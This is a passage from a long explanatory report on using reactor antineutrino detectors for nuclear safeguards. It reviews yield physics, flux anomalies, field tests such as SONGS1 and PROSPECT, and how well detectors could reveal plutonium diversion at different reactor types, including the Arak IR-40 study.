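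If 10% of all fissions shift from uranium-235 to plutonium-239 while the power stays constant, the average yield falls by 3.4% and the number of fissions by 0.4%. The antineutrino count therefore falls by about 3.8%, or 1,600 events a day in the example above. In a light-water reactor with ordinary uranium fuel, the count declines in this way between refuellings and recovers when fresh fuel replaces the oldest. A CANDU receives fresh fuel nearly every day, so once it has settled into normal operation, its fuel composition and antineutrino count should stay almost constant.

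Mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium from the beginning, can reverse the trend. In simulations by Bernstein and colleagues, the count from a core loaded entirely with this fuel rises during the cycle because plutonium-241, which has a yield close to that of uranium-235, accumulates. With about three-quarters mixed-oxide fuel, the two effects nearly cancel and the count hardly changes.

The detector responds to fissions, so an inspector has to calculate the mass of plutonium. The number of fissions in plutonium-239 each second is proportional to its mass, to the density of neutrons in the core and to how readily the isotope splits. The last two come from a computer model of the reactor. Christensen and colleagues found that treating them as constant throughout the fuel cycle caused a typical error of 2% in the plutonium mass for a graphite reactor, and errors of similar size for other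 reactor types. The estimate excludes plutonium outside the core, such as in the storage pool.

### Less power or more plutonium

For a detector in a fixed position, the formula reduces to:

**count rate = detector constant × fuel factor × thermal power**

A 3.8% lower antineutrino count could mean that 10% of fissions have shifted to plutonium-239, or equally that the fuel is unchanged and the power has dropped from 3,000 to about 2,890 MW. An inspector cannot tell which has happened from the total count alone.

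One solution is to measure the power separately, for instance from the flow and temperature of the coolant. The measurement has to be accurate, because a 1% error in the power would shift the estimate by two to three fissions in every hundred. It must also be independent of the operator's declaration if the inspector wants to test that declaration. Dividing each count by the count at the start of the cycle removes a constant error in the declared power, but not one that varies.

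The other solution is to use the energy spectrum, the number of antineutrinos at each energy. A drop in power reduces the count at every energy by the same percentage, while a shift towards plutonium-239 changes the spectrum's shape by reducing the count more at high energies. Christensen and colleagues divided the range from 1.8 to 8 MeV into steps of 0.2 MeV and adjusted the fission rates of the four isotopes until the predicted count in every step matched the simulated data. The fitted rates give both the power and the fuel composition.

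The change in the shape of the energy spectrum is small. Christensen and colleagues give an average energy of about 4.25 MeV for detected antineutrinos from uranium-235 and 4.04 MeV for those from plutonium-239. Shifting ten in every hundred fissions from uranium-235 to plutonium-239 would lower the average energy for the whole core by only about 0.4%, while the count would fall by 3.8%. Measuring the change in shape therefore requires a very stable energy calibration and many more events than a simple count.

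A computer model of the reactor can reduce the error in the plutonium estimate. In a known design, all four fission fractions depend almost entirely on burnup, so the inspector can fit burnup instead of four separate fission rates. For the Yongbyon reactor, this roughly halved the error in the plutonium mass. But the method assumes that the design information and operating history are sound, and an inspector may have reason to doubt them. In that case, Christensen and colleagues recommend fitting the power and fission fractions directly and accepting a moderately larger error.

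### Predictions that disagree with measurements

Physicists predict the yields in two ways. In the conversion method, they measure the electrons emitted alongside the antineutrinos by one isotope's fission products, and use those electrons to calculate the antineutrino spectrum. In the summation method, they add up the known decays of about 800 fission products, many of them poorly measured.

In 2011 two new calculations, which physicists combine as the Huber–Mueller model, raised the predicted yields. Together with other corrections, they implied that earlier experiments had detected about 6% fewer antineutrinos than predicted. Physicists called this shortfall the reactor antineutrino anomaly, and some suspected that the missing antineutrinos had changed into "sterile" neutrinos, a hypothetical type that the detectors could not register.

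An error in the older measurements is a simpler explanation. The Huber–Mueller model uses electron spectra that a laboratory in Grenoble measured in the 1980s. In 2021 researchers at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow remeasured the ratio of the uranium-235 spectrum to the plutonium-239 spectrum and found it about 5% lower. *Study of β Decay Shape Factors in First-Forbidden Transitions* (2026) reports that correcting the uranium spectrum by this amount makes the shortfall statistically insignificant.

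The Daya Bay results of 2025 supported this. The measured average yield was 5.84 ± 0.07, which is 5% below the Huber–Mueller prediction of 6.15 but consistent with the Kurchatov figure of 5.90 and with 5.92 from a summation model published in 2023.

Giunti, Li and Zhang (2026) reopened the question in *Revival of the Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly* by comparing four models with 28 measurements from reactors around the world. The table gives yields in units of 10⁻⁴³ cm² per fission.

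| Model | Uranium-235 yield | Plutonium-239 yield | Fitted ratio of measured to predicted | Significance of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber–Mueller (2011) | 6.74 | 4.40 | 0.934 | 2.6σ |
| Estienne–Fallot (2019) | 6.29 | 4.42 | 0.960 | 1.2σ |
| Kurchatov (2021) | 6.41 | 4.40 | 0.983 | 0.6σ |
| Summation model (2023) | 6.25 | 4.48 | 0.955 | 2.2σ |

The "revival" is the 2.2σ shortfall in the last row, and it depends heavily on how the model's errors are related. The 2023 model treats the errors for the four isotopes as almost independent, whereas in the Kurchatov model they rise and fall together. When Giunti and colleagues applied the Kurchatov error pattern to the 2023 model, the shortfall's significance fell to 0.8σ. The fit also adjusts each isotope's predicted yield within its error, so the ratios are not simple averages. Daya Bay's own total is only 1.4% below the 2023 model's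 prediction. The evidence for a real deficit is therefore weak, and there is good reason to think that physicists have not settled the errors in their predictions.

The discrepancy in the spectrum has been harder to resolve. Daya Bay found more events around 5 MeV than any model predicted, and nobody has yet explained the excess. *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (2026), a review, concludes that reactor data rule out much of the range proposed for sterile neutrinos but do not resolve the discrepancies between flux models.

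For safeguards, the difference in yield between uranium-235 and plutonium-239 matters more than the total yield, because inspectors would use it to estimate plutonium's growing share of fissions from a falling antineutrino count. In 2013 Christensen and colleagues found it reassuring that the models of the time agreed on the ratio of the yields, with plutonium-239 at 64 to 66% of uranium-235, even though they disagreed on the absolute values. The three newer models in the table put the ratio at 69 to 72%. If the average yield fell by 0.2, an inspector would infer that 8.5% of fissions had shifted to plutonium-239 using the Huber–Mueller figures, or 11.3% using the 2023 model.

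The practical remedy is to use measured yields and spectra and to calibrate detectors at reactors with well-known fuel. Even so, Daya Bay's measured plutonium-239 yield is uncertain by 5%, and its measured spectrum for that isotope by 8% near the peak. Measurements at reactors with different fuels would help reduce both uncertainties.

### Coherent scattering

An antineutrino can also bounce off a whole atomic nucleus, a process called coherent scattering. All the neutrons contribute together, so for a heavy nucleus such as germanium the reaction is about a hundred times as likely per kilogram of detector as inverse beta decay, according to the 2019 review by Bernstein and colleagues. In principle, a detector could weigh kilograms instead of tonnes.

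Coherent scattering has no energy threshold. The two beta decays that turn uranium-239 into plutonium-239 emit antineutrinos below 1.8 MeV, which have too little energy to cause inverse beta decay. A sensitive enough coherent-scattering detector might therefore observe plutonium production directly.

Coherent elastic scattering is hard to detect because its only signal is the recoil of the nucleus, which has very little energy. Physicists first observed it in 2017, using neutrinos from a particle accelerator, which are more energetic than reactor antineutrinos. CONUS+, an experiment at the Leibstadt nuclear power plant in Switzerland, made the first detection at a reactor. *Direct observation of coherent elastic antineutrino-nucleus scattering* (2025) reports 395 ± 106 events in 119 days of reactor operation, a 3.7σ result.

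A second run used 5.6 kg of germanium, 20.7 metres from the 3,600 MW core. *Precision measurement of coherent elastic neutrino-nucleus scattering at a nuclear reactor* (Ackermann, Bonet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,565 ± 155 events, compared with a prediction of 1,701 ± 198. This is the most precise reactor measurement of the process so far, but the precision relies on a simulation of the background. When the researchers instead subtracted data taken while the reactor was off, they obtained 1,318 ± 403 events.

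CONUS+ registered about 1.2 events per kilogram of germanium per day. Based on Christensen and colleagues' figures, an ideal scintillator in the same place would produce about nine per kilogram per day. Coherent scattering loses its theoretical advantage because most recoils are too faint for present detectors to register. These detectors respond only to antineutrinos above about 5 MeV, so they cannot yet detect the low-energy antineutrinos from plutonium production.

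Ackermann and colleagues expect another year of data to reduce the random error to about 5%, which is still larger than the 3.8% change in the fuel example. A scintillator detector of a few tonnes could register that change in a day if the power were known well enough.

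## What antineutrino detectors have measured at reactors

The Soviet physicists A. Borovoi and L. Mikaelyan proposed monitoring reactors with antineutrinos in 1978. Since then, several groups have placed detectors beside working reactors to test how well the theory holds in practice. The clearest results come from detectors underground and close to the core. Detectors at the surface would be far easier to install, but cosmic rays there produce much more background.

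### Rovno

The first test began in 1985 at the Rovno power station in Soviet Ukraine, according to *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues, 2025). Borovoi and Mikaelyan's group put half a tonne of liquid scintillator in an underground gallery about 20 metres from the core. The detector recorded almost 1,000 antineutrinos a day, with a signal considerably larger than the background, according to a 2019 review by Bernstein and colleagues.

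The Rovno group tracked the reactor's power over several years and detected when it started and stopped. They also saw the antineutrino count fall over about 300 days as plutonium accounted for a growing share of the fissions, and measured the accompanying change in the energy spectrum. *Reactor Monitoring with Neutrinos* (2007) credits the Bugey experiment in France with finding the same dependence on power and burnup.

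These results confirmed the physics, but inspectors would also need a detector that runs unattended for months. Two US laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, set out to build one.

### SONGS1 at San Onofre

The laboratories installed their detector, SONGS1, at the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station in California. It ran for several years, starting in 2002 or 2003 (accounts differ). In *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*, Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues describe a deliberately simple design: 0.64 tonnes of scintillator in four steel cells, half a metre of shielding, and an outer layer that detected passing cosmic-ray particles.

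The SONGS1 detector stood in a tendon gallery, a ring-shaped tunnel beneath the containment wall. Staff need the gallery only every two or three years, to inspect the steel cables in the concrete. The detector was 24.5 metres from the 3,400 MW core of Unit 2 and about 10 metres below ground. The material overhead blocked cosmic rays as much as 25 metres of water would, and cut the number of muons, their most penetrating component, by a factor of seven. A computer on site analysed the data and sent the results out by telephone modem. The team calibrated the detector with natural gamma rays from the gallery's concrete.

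About 3,800 antineutrinos a day should have reacted in the scintillator. The team expected to register only about a tenth of them, because the criteria used to exclude false events also excluded many real ones. The energy limits accepted 55% of the positrons and 40% of the neutrons. Timing requirements and the electronics kept 59% of the remaining events, and a test of where in the cell the light came from kept 83% of those. This left just under 11%, or a predicted 407 ± 75 events a day.

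During one week with the reactor at full power, SONGS1 recorded 564 antineutrino-like pairs of signals a day. During a week of the refuelling outage, it recorded 105 a day. The difference, 459 ± 16 a day, agrees with the prediction and is more than four times the background. Unrelated signals paired up by chance about 3,700 times a day, but the team could subtract these pairs statistically using their timing.

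#### Shutdowns and power

To recognise a shutdown quickly, Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2008), in *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors*, kept a running score of the hourly counts:

**score = sum over the hours of ln[P(n at full power) ÷ P(n at zero power)]**

Here n is the number of events in an hour, and P is the probability of that number at the given power. The score rises when an hour's count is more likely at full power than at zero power, and falls when it is less likely. The test ends when the score passes +4.6 or −4.6, thresholds that limit false alarms and missed shutdowns to 1% each.

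In one real outage, the test needed about five hours of data to detect the shutdown. It detected a start-up from zero to 80% power within two hours of the reactor reaching that level, but took about 12 hours to confirm the smaller step from 80% to 100%. A refuelling outage lasts weeks or months, so a five-hour delay would still give inspectors early notice that the operator might open the vessel.

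To measure power more precisely, the team divided each count by the average for the previous 28 days. When the operator's records showed the reactor steady at 99.5% of full power, the daily ratios varied by 8.3% and the weekly ratios by 3.0%. Almost all of this was random variation in the counts, so a larger or more efficient detector would have been more precise.

The often-quoted 3% is therefore the accuracy of measuring a change from a known power. If the team had calculated the power from the count alone, the uncertainty in their predicted rate could have made the result wrong by up to about 18%. That uncertainty arose partly because they knew the amount of scintillator in the cells only to within 10%.

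#### Changes in the fuel

At constant power, the antineutrino count at San Onofre should have fallen by about 10% over a fuel cycle and recovered after refuelling. In *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel*, Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) looked for this pattern in 18 months of data from June 2005 to November 2006. They averaged the counts over 30 days and left out one of the detector's four cells because its energy calibration was unstable.

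The data covered the last seven months of one fuel cycle, the refuelling outage and the first six months of the next cycle. During refuelling, the operator removed about 250 kg of plutonium-239 and added fuel containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235. The team observed both the slow decline in the antineutrino count rate and the jump after refuelling. In their reactor simulation, the jump was about 35 events a day. The detector's response drifted by less than 1%, far too little to explain the change.

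To show a whole cycle, the team joined the start of the later cycle to the end of the earlier one. This was reasonable because the reactor had been through many similar cycles, but they had not followed one core from beginning to end. They concluded that such data, combined with the operator's power declarations, could be used to estimate the plutonium-239 produced or removed to within about 100 kg, which is more than 12 significant quantities.

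The following table separates the detector's contribution from the information that the physicists obtained elsewhere.

| Result | From the detector | From the operator or a model |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown recognised in five hours | A lasting drop in hourly counts | Earlier periods of known full and zero power |
| Power followed to 3% | This week's count relative to the previous four weeks | The actual power in those four weeks |
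| Plutonium build-up and refuelling | A slow fall in the count, then a jump | The power history |
| Plutonium limited to about 100 kg | The size of the fall and the jump | The power history, fuel loading and a reactor simulation |

Inspectors could rely less on declarations by comparing one cycle with the next. If an operator runs a reactor the same way each cycle, the fall and the jump should repeat. Bowden and colleagues also suggested using the energy spectrum to estimate the fuel composition without any declaration, but doubted that a detector good enough for that could be as simple and cheap as SONGS1.

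Bowden (2008) reported in *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* that safeguards specialists mostly objected to the flammable scintillator. The group therefore tried two safer materials in the same gallery. A plastic detector, installed in 2007, clearly registered reactor outages. A 250-litre tank of water with gadolinium had so little shielding that the team could hardly establish a signal beyond 3σ.

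### The CANDU at Point Lepreau

An expert panel convened by the IAEA in 2008 suggested trying antineutrino detectors at reactors that are refuelled while operating. The Livermore and Sandia group, with Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose the CANDU reactor at Point Lepreau for a trial.

Each day the operator there replaces only about 14 of the core's 4,560 fuel bundles, or 0.3%, so in steady operation the fuel mixture and the antineutrino count should hardly change. A lasting drift would suggest that the operator had changed the power or the refuelling pattern.

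A CANDU that starts with an entirely new core, as Point Lepreau was about to do after refurbishment, takes several hundred days to reach this steady state. Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2011), in *Development of an Antineutrino Detector to Monitor the Operation of a CANDU6*, pointed out that this period may deserve special attention from inspectors because some of the fuel discharged then has low burnup. They hoped to record the antineutrino count both while it changed and after it levelled off.

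The chosen site was 75 metres from the core. Because it is farther from a less powerful reactor, the antineutrino flux there is about one-fifteenth of that at the San Onofre detector. The group compensated with 3.6 tonnes of scintillator in a single volume and light sensors at both ends, which they expected to at least double the efficiency. Their papers give the reactor's thermal power as 800 MW, evidently by mistake, since the IAEA's *Point Lepreau*, an entry in its reactor database, lists 2,180 MW. Scaling the SONGS1 count for the correct power, greater distance and better detector gives about 330 events a day.

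The detector was complete by June 2012. Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2012) reported in *Online Monitoring of a CANDU6 On-Load Refueled Reactor* that the detector's water shielding cut the chance background by as much as 80%, and they planned to install the detector late that summer. They expected the background to be harder to measure than at San Onofre, because a CANDU's outages are usually shorter than a light-water reactor's.

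The outcome of the Point Lepreau campaign is unclear. Seven years later, Bernstein and colleagues, who included members of the same group, praised the improved detector design in their history of monitoring tests but listed no measurement from the site. The omission suggests that the campaign did not produce a usable signal, but it is weaker evidence than a reported null result. The prediction that a steadily refuelled CANDU gives a flat signal is sound, but it still lacks a published measurement to support it.

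### Towards the surface

Many reactors have no tendon gallery, and few operators would dig one for an inspector. A detector at the surface has more background, so it needs longer to reach the same accuracy. If the background is steady and well known, the time needed to measure the signal to a given accuracy is:

**days needed = (1 + B/S) ÷ (S × a²)**

A detector that counts 300 antineutrinos a day needs about five days to measure that rate with 3% accuracy if the signal is four times the background. It needs 19 days if the background is four times the signal, and 59 days if the background is 15 times the signal. In that last case, an unnoticed 1% rise in the background would also look like a 15% rise in reactor power.

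Most of the figures below come from the review by Bernstein and colleagues. A dash means that they give no figure.

| Detector | Scintillator (tonnes) | Distance from core | Overburden (metres of water) | Antineutrinos a day | Signal to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovno | 0.5 | About 20 m | Underground gallery | Almost 1,000 | Well above 1:1 |
| SONGS1 | 0.64 | 24.5 m | 25 | 459 | 4:1 |
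| NEOS | 1 | – | About 20 or more | About 2,000 | 20:1 |
| Nucifer | 0.8 | 7 m | 12 | Almost 300 | 1:4 |
| PROSPECT | 4 | – | Less than 1 | – | About 1:1 |
| PANDA-360 | – | – | None | – | Below 1:15 |
| miniCHANDLER | 0.08 | – | None | – | – |

NEOS, a physics experiment in a gallery much like the one at San Onofre, had a better scintillator than SONGS1. It used pulse-shape discrimination, which separates particles by how long their flashes of light last. A proton struck by a fast neutron produces a longer flash than a positron, so the software can reject many cosmic-ray events.

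The French Nucifer team placed its detector within 7 metres of the core of OSIRIS, a research reactor of only 70 MW. Working inside the reactor building meant adding heavy shielding against the reactor's gamma rays and going through a lengthy certification process. Nucifer still tracked whether the reactor was on and at what power, with about half the overburden of SONGS1. Bowden wrote in 2008 that Nucifer's designers also planned to measure fuel changes at a commercial reactor, but the 2019 review describes only the research-reactor test.

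Early attempts to detect antineutrinos with little or no overburden failed or nearly failed. A compact detector at Joyo, a fast research reactor in Japan, had found no clear signal by 2008 because of high background. The SONGS1 group's small prototype at San Onofre, housed in a shipping container above ground, rejected background well but was not sensitive enough to register antineutrinos. Japan's PANDA-360, built from plastic bars and gadolinium-coated sheets, gave only a weak hint of whether the reactor was running.

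The breakthrough was PROSPECT, a detector with four tonnes of liquid scintillator divided into narrow segments, 14.5 cm across, and loaded with lithium-6 instead of gadolinium. When lithium-6 captures a neutron, it releases its energy in one small spot, whereas the gamma rays from gadolinium spread through much of the detector. The software could therefore accept only events in which the positron and neutron appeared close together, and it also examined the shape of each pulse. At a research reactor, with overburden equivalent to less than a metre of water, the signal was about as large as the background, and the count clearly rose when the reactor was on and fell when it was off.

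The PROSPECT detector still held several tonnes of liquid. The miniCHANDLER prototype used 80 kg of solid plastic with thin lithium-6 screens, travelled in a road-legal trailer, and could begin taking data within hours of arrival. In several months beside a 2,900 MW reactor, with no overburden, it detected antineutrinos and measured their spectrum. This is good evidence that inspectors could bring a detector to a site at short notice, but they would need a larger version to follow reactor power as closely as SONGS1 did. The British VIDARR project and the American Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator are also developing mobile detectors.

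By 2008, the Neutrinos Angra project had negotiated several possible sites at Brazil's Angra nuclear power plant. Scientific American's *To Catch a Plutonium Thief, Try Antineutrinos* reported that Brazil planned to test detectors above ground. Bowden thought the location promising because the operator was about to build a third reactor and could reserve space in it for a detector. A regional safeguards agency also monitors the plant, and such agencies often try new technology first. The collaboration has since installed a water-filled detector there, and reported detecting antineutrinos by comparing data from 2020 taken with the reactor on and off.

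### Antineutrinos from spent fuel

Long-lived fission products keep emitting antineutrinos after a reactor shuts down. This residual signal is normally less than 1% of the signal from a running reactor. Double Chooz, an experiment at the two-reactor Chooz B plant in northern France, was the first to measure it separately.

Double Chooz's nearer detector was 400 metres from the reactor cores, under shielding equivalent to 115 metres of water. Its innermost tank held 10.3 cubic metres of scintillator, surrounded by another 22.6 cubic metres. At full power, the detector recorded about 900 antineutrinos a day. In 2017 both reactors were off at the same time on four occasions, which gave 17.2 days of usable data.

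Abrahão and colleagues found convincing evidence of the residual signal using two detectors. In the energy range where the signal should be strongest, the first recorded 244 events, of which 106 ± 18 remained after background subtraction, compared with a prediction of 88 ± 7. The significance was 5.9σ. They found no excess at higher energies, where almost none was expected. The second detector, 1.05 km away, recorded a weaker excess of 27 ± 13 events.

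The detector could not distinguish stored fuel from fuel still in the two shut-down cores, although the paper's title suggests a measurement of stored fuel alone. The team calculated that 56% of the antineutrinos came from the cores and 44% from the storage pools. The pools' share is a little over two events a day. Even if all of it came from the roughly 68 assemblies that one refuelling adds, each assembly would contribute only about one event a month. A detector of this size at this distance could confirm that a plant holds a large amount of recently used fuel, but could not detect that one assembly was missing.

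Older fuel would be even harder to detect, because the signal from a spent assembly falls to a hundredth of its original strength within about 15 hours and to a thousandth in about two and a half years. After ten years, more than 90% of what remains comes from yttrium-90, which strontium-90 keeps producing.

### WATCHMAN and distant reactors

All the monitoring tests above took place at the reactor site. The US–British WATCHMAN collaboration designed a detector to test whether off-site monitoring was possible. The design called for a tank with 1,000 tonnes of gadolinium-doped water, underground and 25 km from a pair of reactors in Britain.

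WATCHMAN was the first project designed specifically to demonstrate monitoring at a distance such as 25 km, but the field evidence still comes from experiments built for other purposes. In 2019 Bernstein and colleagues gave 2025 as its planned start of operations. Antineutrinos spread out so much over 25 km that a 3,400 MW reactor would cause at most about six reactions a day in the detector's water, scaling from SONGS1.

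In the early 2000s, the KamLAND detector in Japan recorded antineutrinos from reactors more than 100 km away. More recently, CTV News reported that the SNO+ detector in Ontario had detected antineutrinos from the Bruce, Darlington and Pickering stations, hundreds of kilometres away, in 190 days of data. At the time it contained only pure water, which is much cheaper than scintillator. In both cases the physicists knew where the reactors were and measured their combined signal. Detecting a small undeclared reactor against that signal would be much harder.

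### From demonstrations to inspections

Antineutrino detectors are closest to practical use for recognising shutdowns and tracking relative power at large light-water reactors with space underground. Rovno and SONGS1 both demonstrated this, and NEOS shows that a modern detector could do it faster. The effect of changing fuel composition on the antineutrino signal is equally well established, but interpreting it at SONGS1 required the operator's power record. PROSPECT and miniCHANDLER have made detection itself credible at the surface.

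San Onofre was also an easy test in one respect, because the physicists had the operator's records and no reason to doubt them. PNNL's blind test of the graphite method at Trawsfynydd was more demanding. Inspectors would learn more from a comparable antineutrino test, in which physicists reconstructed an undisclosed power history, than from another demonstration that the antineutrino count follows the known power.

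These detectors all belonged to research projects, and the IAEA used none of them in routine inspections. In 2025, Abrahão and colleagues still described safeguards as a potential application.

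## Whether antineutrinos could reveal a diversion

SONGS1 recorded a refuelling at San Onofre that removed about 250 kg of plutonium-239 from the core. An inspector looking for a diversion would have to detect the removal of 8 kg, ideally within three months. Whether an antineutrino detector could do that depends mainly on the size and type of the reactor.

### Eight kilograms in a large power reactor

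In 2001, before SONGS1 had recorded anything, Bernstein and colleagues estimated how sensitive such a detector would have to be. As a rough rule, they found that exchanging plutonium for uranium changes the antineutrino count by half the percentage of the core's fissile material involved. The largest power reactors contain about 3,000 kg of fissile material, so for one significant quantity:

**change in count ≈ ½ × 8 kg ÷ 3,000 kg ≈ 0.13%**

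SONGS1 recorded 459 antineutrinos a day, so even without any background it would have needed more than three years to reduce its random error to 0.13%.

The same paper nevertheless gave optimistic estimates for a one-tonne detector only 10 metres from a 3,000 MW reactor, where it would record about 10,000 events a day. If someone replaced fuel containing 8 kg of plutonium with fresh fuel, the calculated chance of detection was 82% within 30 days and 99.8% within 90. The calculation assumed that inspectors knew the initial fuel loading and the fission rate precisely.

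Even with that assumption, these probabilities look too high. The simulated core held 2,700 kg of fissile material, so by the paper's rule the count would change by about 0.15%. Over 90 days the random error would be about 0.11%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would detect a change that small only about 40% of the time. The paper doesn't give its false-alarm rate, and a rate above 5% may explain the difference.

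*Detection of Antineutrinos for Non-Proliferation* (2005), by Nieto, Hayes and colleagues at Los Alamos, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated a pressurised-water reactor whose antineutrino count fell by about 5% over a normal fuel cycle, then supposed that the operator replaced more fuel than it had declared at a refuelling. Replacing an extra third of the core would shift the count by 10%, which a detector could easily register. Replacing an extra tenth made only a small difference, although that much fuel contains many significant quantities. For one or two extra assemblies, the change was below 1%, and they judged that antineutrino monitoring was unlikely to detect it.

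The two papers largely agree about the size of the signal but disagree about whether anyone could measure and predict the count well enough to use it. Nieto and colleagues pointed out that two standard computer programs differed by more than 10% in their predicted amounts of several fission products. They thought measurements at a reactor with known fuel were the best way to find out how accurate the method could be.

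In their 2019 review, Bernstein and colleagues claimed that antineutrino measurements could determine the plutonium in a multi-gigawatt reactor's core to 1–2%, more accurately than any other practical method. If plutonium builds up steadily and the operator replaces a third of the fuel at a time, a core of 200 assemblies, each containing about 4 kg of plutonium at discharge, contains about 270 kg just after refuelling and 530 kg just before the next refuelling. An error of 1–2% is therefore between 3 and 11 kg. If the quoted accuracy is one standard deviation, the smallest loss an inspector could detect with 90% confidence would be between about 4 and 18 kg.

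At best, the method might detect the loss of one significant quantity from a large core, but an inspector could not count on it. It would also need a far better detector than SONGS1, whose data gave the plutonium content only to within about 100 kg.

Stewart, Abou-Jaoude and Erickson studied how to detect diversion assembly by assembly in *Employing antineutrino detectors to safeguard future nuclear reactors from diversions* (Nature Communications, 2019). They simulated two types of reactor and a detector based on PROSPECT, which had worked at the surface beside a research reactor. Georgia Tech, Erickson's university, quoted her as calling the assembly-level analysis "critical to our understanding of the limitations on antineutrino detectors".

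Georgia Tech also made a stronger claim in its announcement, that a State could not hide a change in how its reactor operated because nobody can shield antineutrinos. That is true of a large change in power or fuel, but random variation and background can hide the signal from a 0.13% change without any shielding.

### Limits by reactor type

Smaller reactors contain less plutonium, so 8 kg is a larger share of it. Christensen and colleagues simulated several reactor types in their 2013 study and found that one formula reproduced the results to within a few per cent:

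**error in plutonium mass = 1.942 kg × g × L × √(P ÷ (M × t))**

- L is the distance from the core in metres.
- P is the thermal power in megawatts.
- M is the mass of the detector in tonnes.
- t is the measuring time in days.
- g is the mass of plutonium in the core divided by the number of plutonium fissions per second, in units of 10⁻¹⁶ kg·s. It is small when each kilogram of plutonium undergoes many fissions.

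The error is one standard deviation, and it must be below about 4.9 kg to detect 8 kg with 90% confidence. The table applies the formula to 90 days of measurement by a 5-tonne detector 15 metres from the core.

| Reactor type | g | Example | Error for the example | Highest power that meets the 8 kg goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water, low-enriched uranium | 0.108 | 3,000 MW power reactor | 8.1 kg | About 1,000 MW |
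| Heavy-water, natural uranium | 0.299 | 40 MW, like the Arak design | 2.6 kg | About 140 MW |
| Light-water research reactor, highly enriched fuel with natural-uranium targets | 0.337 | 8 MW, like North Korea's IRT | 1.3 kg | About 110 MW |
| Graphite, natural uranium | 2.889 | 20 MW, like Yongbyon | 18 kg | About 1.5 MW |

The limit is about 1 GW of thermal power for light-water reactors and about 0.1 GW for heavy-water reactors. Most reactors that supply electricity exceed 1 GW, and Christensen and colleagues say the method would have difficulty meeting the IAEA's goal at those reactors. Many small modular reactors would fall below 1 GW.

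Antineutrino monitoring performs poorly at graphite reactors because their fuel produces little power per tonne. North Korea's Yongbyon reactor produces about 0.4 MW of heat per tonne of uranium, compared with about 40 MW in a pressurised-water reactor. Each kilogram of its plutonium therefore undergoes few fissions and adds little to the antineutrino signal, which makes Yongbyon an unusually hard test of the method.

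The heavy-water limit should not be applied directly to a commercial CANDU, because it comes from a model reactor that produces less than 5 MW per tonne of uranium. A 2,060 MW CANDU produces about 24 MW per tonne. A kilogram of plutonium is easier to detect in the CANDU, but working out how much easier would require a separate calculation.

All these figures are also based on the optimistic assumptions that the detector registers every antineutrino interaction, that background does not interfere, and that physicists know the energy spectrum for each isotope. However, they do not depend on a declaration of the reactor's power.

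At a research reactor, the antineutrino count rate may be enough to reveal undeclared plutonium production, without the spectrum. Bernstein and colleagues gave the example of a 10 MW heavy-water reactor that produces about 2 kg of plutonium a year. If the operator secretly ran it at 44 MW, it would produce about five times as much. A one-tonne detector 10 metres away would then record about 220 antineutrinos a day instead of 50. An inspector could tell from this difference that the declared power was wrong, even without a precise model of the core.

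### The Arak study

The most detailed proposal for monitoring a small reactor concerned the IR-40 at Arak in Iran, a heavy-water reactor with a design power of 40 MW. It could have produced about 10 kg of plutonium a year and was well suited to weapons production, which worried governments. Iran said the reactor was for medical isotopes and research.

*Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2014) describes a hypothetical case in which inspectors temporarily lose access. The reactor runs under full safeguards for 270 days, by which time its core contains about 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. It then shuts down, and inspectors cannot watch it for a month. When they return, the reactor is closed and running again, and they need to know whether it still contains the old core.

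A fresh core would have less plutonium than the old one, so the detector would record fewer events below about 4 MeV and more above. In one comparison, 90 days of data distinguished at 5.5σ between cores whose plutonium content differed by about 7 kg. The spectrum changes over a broad range of energies, so the detector does not need especially good energy resolution.

The error in the plutonium mass after 90 days was 1.2 kg, less than half the 2.6 kg in the table, mainly because the researchers used a computer model of the reactor to link the fission rates of the different isotopes. An inspector could detect the removal of as little as 1.9 kg with 90% confidence, and could recognise a complete change of core in about seven days with the same confidence. Each 90-day measurement does not depend on earlier ones, so the detector would not have to be running before access lapsed.

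Several assumptions lie behind these results:

- The reactor runs at its full 40 MW after the inspectors return.
- The inspectors know its design well enough to model the core.
- The detector stands against the outside wall, 17.5 metres from the core by the study's estimate. The 2019 review gives the distance as 20 metres.
- The detector registers as many events as a perfect 5-tonne one. A real detector would need a mass of 10 to 15 tonnes.
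- It rejects enough background to work at the surface.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the background were steady and as large as the signal, as it was for PROSPECT, recognising a new core would take roughly two weeks. It would take about five weeks if the background were four times the signal, as at the French Nucifer detector. Either time would still be useful. An unstable background would be worse, because an inspector could mistake its changes for changes in the fuel.

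The study also covered a reactor that stays shut down. Fission products in the old core would keep emitting antineutrinos, though the detector would record only one or two a day between one and three months after shutdown. According to the study's calculations, measurements starting within a month of shutdown could confirm with 90% confidence, within another 30 days, that the core was still there. With so few events, confirmation depends heavily on rejecting cosmic-ray background.

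Replacing the natural uranium with fuel enriched to about 3% would have cut the reactor's plutonium production from 10 to 3.9 kg a year. A single antineutrino measurement could not reveal which fuel was inside, because both cores pass through nearly the same mixture of uranium and plutonium fissions, though the natural-uranium core does so faster. Inspectors could tell the two apart in about 160 days by tracking how the mixture changes.

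Nobody could test these predictions at Arak, because the reactor never operated. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries, Iran removed the core vessel and filled it with concrete, and a redesign began. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor, by then called Khondab, in June 2025. The IAEA said the reactor contained no nuclear material.

Christensen and colleagues said the method still needed better background rejection, more rugged detectors and a precise calibration of reactor antineutrino spectra. They hoped Iran might volunteer the reactor for a full-scale demonstration.

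### Mixed-oxide fuel, breeders and fusion plants

Some governments have considered using surplus weapons plutonium as fuel in power reactors, which would leave it inside highly radioactive spent fuel. The other parties to any agreement to do this would want to confirm that the plutonium went into the core. An antineutrino detector could do this more easily than it could detect a missing assembly, because far more plutonium is involved.

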